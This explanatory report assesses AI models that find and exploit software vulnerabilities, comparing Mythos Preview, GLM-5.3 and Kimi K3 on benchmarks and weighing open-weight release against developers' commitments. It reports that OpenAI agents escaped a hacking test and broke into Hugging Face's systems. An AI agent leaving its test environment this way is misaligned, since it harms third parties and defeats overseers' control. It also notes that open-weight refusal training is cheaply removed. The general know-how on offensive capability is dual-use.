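# Vulnerability-finding AI built outside the labs that restrict it, and the time it leaves defenders

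## What does it mean for an AI system to find vulnerabilities on its own?

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the software do something its owner never intended. People have long found vulnerabilities by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for a crash. Large language models can now find them too when they run as agents, with tools that let them read files, run commands and act on the results. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding vulnerabilities to release to the public. Anthropic gave selected defenders access first, through its Project Glasswing.

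That arrangement gives defenders time, but how much depends on how soon another developer builds a comparable model and lets anyone use it. The developers closest to doing so are mostly Chinese. Judging how close they are is hard because "finds vulnerabilities on its own" can describe several different tasks, and a model may do one well and another hardly at all.

### From discovery to an installed patch

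FreeBSD, a free operating system, had a mistake in its file-sharing code for 17 years before Mythos Preview found it. Throughout that time the mistake was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical report on the model, describes the search. Anthropic's staff put the program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a short instruction to look for a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files. Each copy read its code, guessed at a mistake, ran the program to check, and wrote either a report or a note that it had found nothing.

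A suspected vulnerability still needs confirming. This is fairly easy for errors in how a program handles memory, because tools called sanitizers stop the program with a detailed error as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. Logic errors are harder to confirm. If a login page admits someone without a password, nothing crashes, so somebody has to judge what the page was meant to do. Anthropic had another copy of the model review each report, then paid outside experts to check the most serious ones. The experts had reviewed 198 reports by April and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That is a good rate, but it is Anthropic's own figure and covers a small part of the thousands of findings the company claims.

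The next step is to write an exploit, which is working code that uses the vulnerability to carry out an attack. Mythos Preview produced one for the FreeBSD flaw after several hours of scanning, and it gave anyone on the internet complete control of the server, with no account needed. Exploits are also useful to defenders. Someone who only read the FreeBSD code might have assumed that a standard protection made the mistake harmless, and Carlini and colleagues admit they might have assumed the same. The exploit proved that the protection did not cover that piece of code.

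The finder then reports the flaw privately to the maker and withholds the details while the maker writes a patch. Anthropic withholds them for up to 90 days, plus another 45. The process slows down at this stage because people do most of the work. When Anthropic published its report on 7 April, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

A patch protects only the machines where it is installed. Once the patch is public, the zero-day becomes a known flaw, or "n-day", and the danger may rise for anyone who has not updated, because an attacker can study the patch to find the mistake. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to known flaws. They also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts on those 40 gave an ordinary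 user full control of the machine.

In the FreeBSD case, "on its own" means that no human took part between the first request and the finished exploit. People still chose the target, set up the machine, paid for the computing and decided what to do with the result, but no expert guided the model in between. An outside security company had already got an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. By contrast, according to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for a serious vulnerability in the evening and had a complete exploit by morning.

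### Finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it

Models differ most at the exploit stage. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic used it to find 112 bugs that it reported to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. But the model produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, using flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 further cases.

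Even Mythos Preview finds more flaws than it can exploit. It found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better at attacks that start from an existing account on the machine, combining two, three or four flaws into a working exploit in nearly a dozen cases. It also found a flaw in the software that cloud companies use to keep customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

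An attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender can often fix a flaw knowing only where it is. A model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly therefore helps defenders more than attackers, and until early 2026 the best models were roughly like this. The worry about Mythos Preview, and about any rival to it, is mostly about how well they exploit flaws.

### What three common tests measure

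Most comparisons between models rest on a few benchmarks, and they test different stages of the process.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. It uses 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the standard version, the model gets the code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw, which usually includes its type and rough location. The model must then write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. Running the input on the patched version is meant to check that the model has triggered the right flaw.

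A CyberGym score is hard to interpret without its difficulty level, because the level sets how much help the model gets, and that changes the score a great deal. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, succeeded 3.5% of the time when it had the code but no description of the vulnerability. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a blog post by an IT vendor, reports success rates of 9.4% when the model had the description and 17.1% when it also had the crash location and the patch.

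Scores have also risen so high that the test no longer separates the best models. Wang and colleagues recorded a best result of 22%, while Mythos Preview comes close to the maximum. The standard test doesn't measure discovery, since the description indicates roughly where to look, and it doesn't cover writing exploits or patches. It includes memory errors, almost all in C and C++ code, but no logic flaws. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), adds patch writing.

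The same paper shows that crash counts can greatly overstate how many new flaws a model has found. While trying to reproduce old flaws, the models accidentally produced 759 inputs that crashed the patched programs. Only 35 of these still crashed the latest versions, and people who analysed those by hand found 9 distinct zero-days. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues let models search freely for flaws in 431 projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 zero-days. The share of crashes that prove to be zero-days depends heavily on the set-up, so a claim that a model has found thousands of flaws is hard to assess without knowing who checked them.

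ExploitBench starts where CyberGym stops. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, took 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. They chose V8 because it is a hard target, and they left its defences switched on. The model gets a description of the flaw and the patch, and has 300 turns, a turn being one round of thinking plus one action. The score counts 16 capabilities in five tiers:

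- reaching the faulty code;
- triggering the flaw, for instance by causing a crash;
- gaining some control over memory inside the sandbox, an enclosure that V8 uses to contain damage;
- extending that control beyond the sandbox;
- taking over the program and running code of the attacker's choice.

Software grades each attempt using secret values that change on every run, so a model cannot pass by claiming success or copying an answer from an old write-up. Each model had three tries at each flaw. Mythos Preview reached the top level, running its own code, on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models in the comparison did so under the same conditions, though one of them, GPT-5.5, did so on one flaw when it ran inside OpenAI's own coding tool. Extra turns would probably not have closed the gap, because the weaker models mostly got stuck while they still had turns left.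 An attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204 on average, compared with about $51 for GPT-5.5.

A high ExploitBench score shows that a model can turn a known flaw in one very well-defended program into code execution in a laboratory. The benchmark does not test whether the model can discover flaws. Lee and Brumley also exclude the work of making an exploit usable in the field, such as avoiding security software and handling uncertainty about the target's exact version, and they warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks.

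The third test covers a whole network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks. The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines. Its goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to take data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A month later, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

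This network has no security staff or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Its designers also deliberately included a path to the goal, which a real network might not have. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but that the test does not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* similarly criticizes the use of passive targets in general and calls for tests with active defenders. The limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) also matters, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt.

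None of these three scores measures the ability to find unknown flaws in real software, which is what put Mythos Preview in the news.

### Anthropic's claims and Epoch AI's check

Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to (Carlini and colleagues). The oldest flaw it had found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD had cost under $20,000 in total. Anthropic also said that it had not trained the model to do this, and that the ability came from general progress in coding and reasoning. If so, any developer that makes its models much better at programming may also make them good at attacking software, without intending to.

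Outsiders could check little of what Anthropic claimed at the time, because almost all the flaws were unpatched and the company withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that it can later prove it had them. Anthropic sells access to its models and benefits when they look formidable, so the claims needed independent checking.

Anthropic said it withheld the model because the same skills serve attack and defence. The choice was voluntary. A footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the announcement, states that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules on dangerous capabilities, did not require it. The decision was also somewhat smaller than the headlines suggested, since the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, as Anthropic's Logan Graham noted in Axios'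 *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The announcement, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, tied the wider release of such models to better safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks meant to prevent misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic opened Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 is a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. Since then the restriction has applied mainly to versions with some of those safeguards lifted.

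Two days after that release, the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence that assesses the two skills separately and reaches different conclusions about each. For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were level. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one defenders received, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

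Several of the index's inputs come from the developers' own reports, so it is not fully independent of them. But the leap in exploitation looks real, because the results from ExploitBench and AISI's range, which other people ran, also suggest it.

Epoch AI is much less sure about discovery. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised, although recognising a flaw that somebody has already pointed out is presumably easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely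 used and heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that AI systems were already very good at discovery, but it could also mean that curl has few flaws left to find. The advantage Epoch AI sees for Mythos Preview in discovery is fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. That may matter a lot, since human checking is the slow part.

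### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Anthropic could make these choices because Mythos Preview is a closed model. Its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what it can do, stay on computers that Anthropic controls, and users reach the model only through a service. Anthropic can refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, improve a filter that has failed, or withdraw the model.

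An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. noze gives the example of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai with about 753 billion parameters, which is free to download under the permissive MIT licence. A model of that size normally needs expensive hardware, but noze describes software that runs it slowly with about 25 gigabytes of memory. Openness also helps defenders because a bank or hospital, for example, can examine its own code without sending it to another company.

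Safeguards are weaker on a model that users can download. Filters and account checks are part of the developer's service, so they do not come with the files. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user can remove it with further training. The developer also cannot see who holds copies or delete them. If it discovers after release that the model builds exploits better than it had thought, it can take the files off its own page and stop publishing successors, but existing copies will keep working.

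This also affects how to read comparisons between open-weight and closed models. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested a Chinese model together with AISI, it switched off the safeguards on the American closed models to measure their full ability. The resulting scores measure the gap in skill between the models. The gap in what an attacker can actually get is smaller, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model has its full ability, while the public gets the closed models only with safeguards on.

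## Which developers have made no deployment commitments?

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once its files are published, so what its developer does before release matters more than anything it does afterwards. A deployment commitment is a public promise, or a legal duty, to test a model for dangerous capabilities and to limit its release accordingly. Both American and Chinese developers have made such commitments, though people often assume that only American developers have. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the same international pledge as Anthropic and OpenAI two years before it released its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Many other large Chinese developers have signed a similar pledge in China.

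The promises are weak, though. Only one of the five arrangements that apply to Chinese developers is compulsory, and it mostly concerns political content.

| Arrangement | Is it binding? | Does it cover hacking ability? | Who checks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | No | Only if the developer lists it as a severe risk | The developer |
| Chinese industry association's commitments (2024) | No | The testing clause does not mention it | The developer, which reports on itself |
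| Filing with the Chinese internet regulator | Yes | No, the standards concern content | The regulator |
| National AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025) | No | Yes, as one risk in a long list | No one in particular |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework (2025) | No | Yes, with its own tests | The laboratory, on models it picks |

### The Seoul pledge and its Chinese counterpart

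At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, named Zhipu.ai among them in its press release. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit. In February 2025 the UK government added more signatories to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories, apparently including MiniMax, a developer backed by Alibaba and Tencent.

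Each signatory promises to publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses the risks of its models and at what point it would consider a severe risk intolerable. If its safeguards cannot keep the risk below that point, it promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company chooses its own thresholds, so a company that never names hacking as a severe risk has promised nothing about it. The pledge is also voluntary, and no outside body can rule that a company has broken it.

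The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of a Chinese government research academy, released the Chinese version in December 2024. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules, also names Baidu and Huawei and classes the document as self-regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found the document's language very close to the Seoul pledge's.

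Signatories of the Chinese pledge promise to red-team a model, or deliberately attack it to find its failures, before every release or update. For large models, the clause gives priority to general understanding and reasoning, and to performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It does not mention finding or exploiting software flaws, so a company could fully keep this promise without ever testing for the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

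The companies check their own compliance. DeepSeek and several other signatories reportedly disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the commitments. Outsiders can compare these disclosures with later conduct, but a company describing its own testing has little reason to draw attention to what it left out.

### What the Chinese state requires

Chinese developers do face one compulsory check before release. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that anyone who launches a model legally in China must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards. To see what those standards involve, the project tried three approved chatbots, from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. This topic falls under "undermining national unity" in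 the sample questions that developers use for testing.

All three companies had either signed a safety pledge or helped to draft the standard. "AI safety" in this context therefore means something quite different from what Anthropic means by it. China has the machinery for a compulsory test before release, but uses it to control what a model tells people. (A separate Chinese rule requires companies to report newly found flaws to the state, but it concerns the flaws and places no limit on releasing models.)

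China's national framework does mention hacking. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published the first edition of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second edition a year later. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second edition refines the list of risks and introduces principles for grading them. A guide of the same name from the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, *AI Safety Governance Framework*, lists "cyberattack misuse" among the risks, along with others such as misinformation and defects that spread when developers reuse a model.

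The second edition also responds to the worldwide spread of open-source models, according to a later analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Carnegie says the framework is not binding, but gives sector regulators a scheme for grading risks that they are meant to adapt. New binding rules do not seem likely soon. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the regulator has not hurried to make new binding law since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence by updating the framework each year.

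### The Shanghai tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has gone further than the other Chinese bodies by setting thresholds for hacking ability and testing models against them. It wrote its framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and published test results in July 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) distinguishes red lines, outcomes nobody should accept, from yellow lines, concrete scenarios that could lead to them. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer may deploy it routinely while monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk.

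In one cyber test, the model had to break into servers and find a hidden piece of text. In the other, it had to analyse a vulnerability and turn it into a working exploit by itself, the skill that distinguished Mythos Preview. The laboratory tested 18 models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. None crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but newer models were gradually scoring worse on safety in this area.

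That reassurance is out of date. The laboratory only considered 18 models, none of them from Zhipu, and all were available by 10 July 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The laboratory also cannot make other developers follow its zones. An open-weight developer would find it hard to comply with the yellow zone, which calls for controlled deployment.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

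Z.ai released its previous model, GLM-5.2, to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. In GLM-5.3's model card (the description that accompanies the files), Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew "faster than we expected" during post-training. Z.ai also reports that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks.

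According to Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the announcement, Z.ai gave a selected group of launch partners access first and promised to widen the group over time. It reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. It also said that it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai presented these arrangements as a more open alternative to the restrictions on Anthropic's models, and offered to audit selected open-source projects.

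Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights. His firm promotes such practices in China, so he has a reason to welcome this delay, but he is also well placed to know of earlier cases. If he is right, 20 months passed between the Chinese industry pledge and the first delay publicly justified this way.

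The delay in releasing the weights did not prevent all use of the model. While they were still pending, DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed the model as available through Z.ai's paid service, with subscriptions from $18 a month.

It is much less clear that the assessment could have changed the outcome. Z.ai announced an approximate release date before the assessment was complete. According to noze, the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early and eleven days after the announcement. The model card reports scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the security assessment, and it names no threshold above which Z.ai would have withheld the weights. Z.ai may have had such a threshold and GLM-5.3 may have stayed below it, but without that information outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its Seoul promise.

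Eleven days is also a short time to fix flaws. A software maker that heard about a flaw from one of Z.ai's partners on the first day would have had those eleven days to patch it before the weights came out, about an eighth of the 90 days that Anthropic normally allows. The delay could still have helped with a few urgent cases, particularly if the partners knew which software to check first.

### What remained of the safeguards

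Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modify or use GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The only safeguard people get when they download the model is its refusal training. That training seems to have had some effect, since early users complained that GLM-5.3 refused more requests than GLM-5.2. But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted about GLM-5.2, and doing so is cheap.

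The model has also spread widely. Its download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions, made by other people to run on smaller machines.

Z.ai seems to have been less cautious with a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the company let the public try it for free before launch under a false name, Ox-Alpha. Its weights were already public when DeepLearning.AI wrote that the larger model's were still to come. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash almost five times as often as GLM-5.3. A smaller model is presumably worse at writing exploits, but holding back the largest model does less good if a capable smaller one is already available.

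Reports differ on the licence, partly because Z.ai changed it between models. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash have the standard MIT licence. GLM-5.3 has a separate licence, which noze describes as the MIT text almost word for word, with one added condition. The condition applies to any company that sells access to models as a service and whose revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months. Such a company "must pass Z.AI's security review" before using the model commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers.

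The security review may offer some protection, because GLM-5.3 is so large that many people will rent it from cloud companies, which can screen requests and close accounts. But the threshold for review is so high that only the very largest providers meet it. Smaller hosts and criminal groups with their own hardware need no review. The licence also exempts services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere, and products that build the model into particular features.

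A commercial motive seems at least as likely. Brand and Lambert place the clause in a wider trend among leading Chinese developers. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells access to the model or fine-tunes it for others. MiniMax M3's licence also has a revenue threshold, along with a list of prohibited uses. The list does address misuse, though an attacker is unlikely to obey it.

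Z.ai's own pages also differ slightly on the model's size. The model card lists GLM-5.3 at 753 billion parameters, while Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion, with 40 billion active at a time. The two models share the same base, so the pages probably differ in which parameters they count.

Z.ai needed no outside approval for any of this, apart from whatever filing Chinese law required. The most detailed outside check of a Z.ai model has come from CAISI, a US government body, which examined GLM-5.2 for its hacking ability and for how easily an attacker could hijack it while it works as an agent. The examination came after the release, so it could inform defenders but not influence the decision to release the model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models, but less resistant than the closed American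 ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking.

### American commitments are mostly voluntary too

Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote most of their own rules. Anthropic's rules did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks. But developers write these frameworks themselves, much as they do under the Seoul pledge.

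Anthropic had made one of the best-known American promises, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, two months before it announced Mythos Preview, it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

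One argument for this condition is that if one company pauses while its rivals carry on, the most capable model may end up with a developer who cares less about safety. But the condition also makes Anthropic's restraint depend on how far behind its rivals are, so each capable model from a rival, Chinese or American, gives the company less reason to stop. The Seoul pledge, which Anthropic also signed, has no exception for a company without a lead, and it is unclear which promise Anthropic would keep if the two conflicted.

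The two countries' leading developers differ more in their practices than in their commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws, and DeepLearning.AI contrasts this permanent approach with Z.ai's temporary one. Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 when it opened the model to everyone, whereas Z.ai gave up control of GLM-5.3 after less than two weeks.

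This follows from the choice between open and closed models and has little to do with nationality, since American companies publish weights too. Brand and Lambert note that Google and Meta have moved their open models to Apache 2.0, a permissive standard licence, just as the leading Chinese developers have started to add restrictions. If an American company published the weights of a model as capable as GLM-5.3, it would have no more control over them than Z.ai has over its own.

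OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 within three days, warning that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He may well be right, but OpenAI sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. His warning also came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts most open models. No rule about public release would have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

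Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in because safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping. Strict safeguards can therefore obstruct a defender during an emergency, which is Z.ai's best practical argument for its approach.

### Developers outside China and the United States

Companies outside the two leading countries have also signed the Seoul pledge, including Mistral AI in France, Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi. But the signatures date from 2024 and early 2025, and more companies now publish capable open models. Brand and Lambert's survey from September 2026 includes recent releases from Motif Technologies and RedNote, a Chinese social network. If any serious developer has made no commitment, it is more likely to be a newcomer like these than one of the established Chinese companies.

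Little is publicly known about model-building in Russia, Iran and North Korea. In Russia, the state-controlled bank Sber makes a family of language models called GigaChat, and the technology company Yandex makes another. No model from the three countries appears in Z.ai's comparison of leading systems or among the 18 that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested. This is weak evidence that they lack a good model, since the testers chose models that were well known and easy to obtain, and a government could keep a good one secret.

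There is better evidence that these countries use models built elsewhere. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to Russia, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, writing scripts and drafting deceptive messages. OpenAI closed the accounts it identified, but Z.ai cannot cut off a group that has downloaded GLM-5.3.

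## What can the strongest Chinese models do?

GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, turns known flaws into working exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld in April. It is weaker than the newest American models, by a wide margin on some tests. Its ability to find unknown flaws is much less certain, because almost every test so far uses flaws that people had already found or deliberately planted.

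Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released a month earlier, is the other Chinese model that outsiders have examined closely. It can carry out long attacks on weak networks, but in a joint British and American test it never took full control of a well-defended program.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published joint results on 23 July, so outsiders had a rough idea of what the model could do before the weights were due.

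CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. All of Kimi K3's points were for partial progress. It achieved arbitrary code execution, the benchmark's top level, on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. With a sample of 41 flaws, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, but that would still be far below the rate of the most capable models.

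Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Its average was close to the 16 steps Opus 4.6 averaged in AISI's earlier tests. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best two in 6 and 7 of ten attempts.

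The two institutes call these results preliminary. How they had to host Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran its own copy of Kimi K3 through three sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on the first set, which consists of short technical problems. The second set, CyScenarioBench, consists of attacks with many steps that depend on one another. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of these attacks, which no publicly evaluated model had done by the end of 2025. The third set, FrontierCyber, consists of open-ended research into flaws in real software.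 Kimi K3 made some progress on it but completed none of the tasks.

Both assessments found that Kimi K3 could sustain a long attack. Irregular says it can adapt publicly known exploit techniques to new environments, a skill that is more useful against a company that has fallen behind on its updates than against a modern browser.

### Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it compared the model with Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Nobody had independently verified these results at the time.

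GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is about 11 of the benchmark's 1,507 flaws, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Z.ai also may not have reported a lead consistently. EvoLink (2026), a blog post by a company that resells access to models, says the Chinese documentation gives 83.5%, which would put GLM-5.3 just behind. noze adds that Z.ai's score does not appear on the leaderboard that CyberGym's maintainers keep. CyberGym does not test discovery, so even a clear lead would not show that GLM-5.3 is better at it.

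Z.ai's other results were much less favorable. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 gained less from the extra time, falling from 58% of Mythos 5's total to 53%. KrASIA reports that Z.ai conceded the model was weaker at deeper exploitation. These results are easier to believe because a company has little reason to invent figures that make its product look worse than a rival's.

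One small test of discovery was run outside Z.ai. In an August article on GLM-5.3, the security company Semgrep compared how well models find flaws in code, using an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of the flaws that it finds. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%, below the 26.8% of its predecessor GLM-5.2 and well below Kimi K3's 36.9%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the extra training that made GLM-5.3 much better at exploits did not improve its ability to find flaws.

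That reading may be too strong. In the same test, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 36.4% and the newer Opus 4.8 only 23.6%, so the scores don't follow general ability very closely. Semgrep also chose the test and sells tools for finding flaws in code. The test's clearest result is that each real flaw GLM-5.3 found cost about $0.15, compared with $1.04 for Opus 4.8.

### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

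Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that the company had expected other developers to catch up with Mythos Preview and that "those models have now arrived".

Their main evidence is ExploitBench. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. The usual way to check whether such a gap exceeds chance is to divide it by its standard error, the typical size of the random variation in the difference. Both models together succeeded in 106 of 820 attempts, or 12.9%, which gives:

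z = (0.1366 − 0.1220) / √(0.129 × 0.871 × 2/410) ≈ 0.62

A z of 0.62 gives a p-value of about 0.53, so if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly half of such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 3-percentage-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. The test therefore found no statistically significant difference, but it could have missed a moderate one.

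The formula assumes 410 independent attempts, but the attempts weren't independent. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, which works out at ten attempts per flaw, and a model that exploits a flaw once will probably exploit it again. The whole gap of six could come from a single flaw that Mythos Preview exploited six times out of ten and GLM-5.3 never did. For estimating how the models would compare on other flaws, the effective sample size is closer to 41 than to 410, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the formula suggests. For a rerun on the same 41 flaws, it could be smaller, since each model would tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. A better test would compare the models flaw by flaw.

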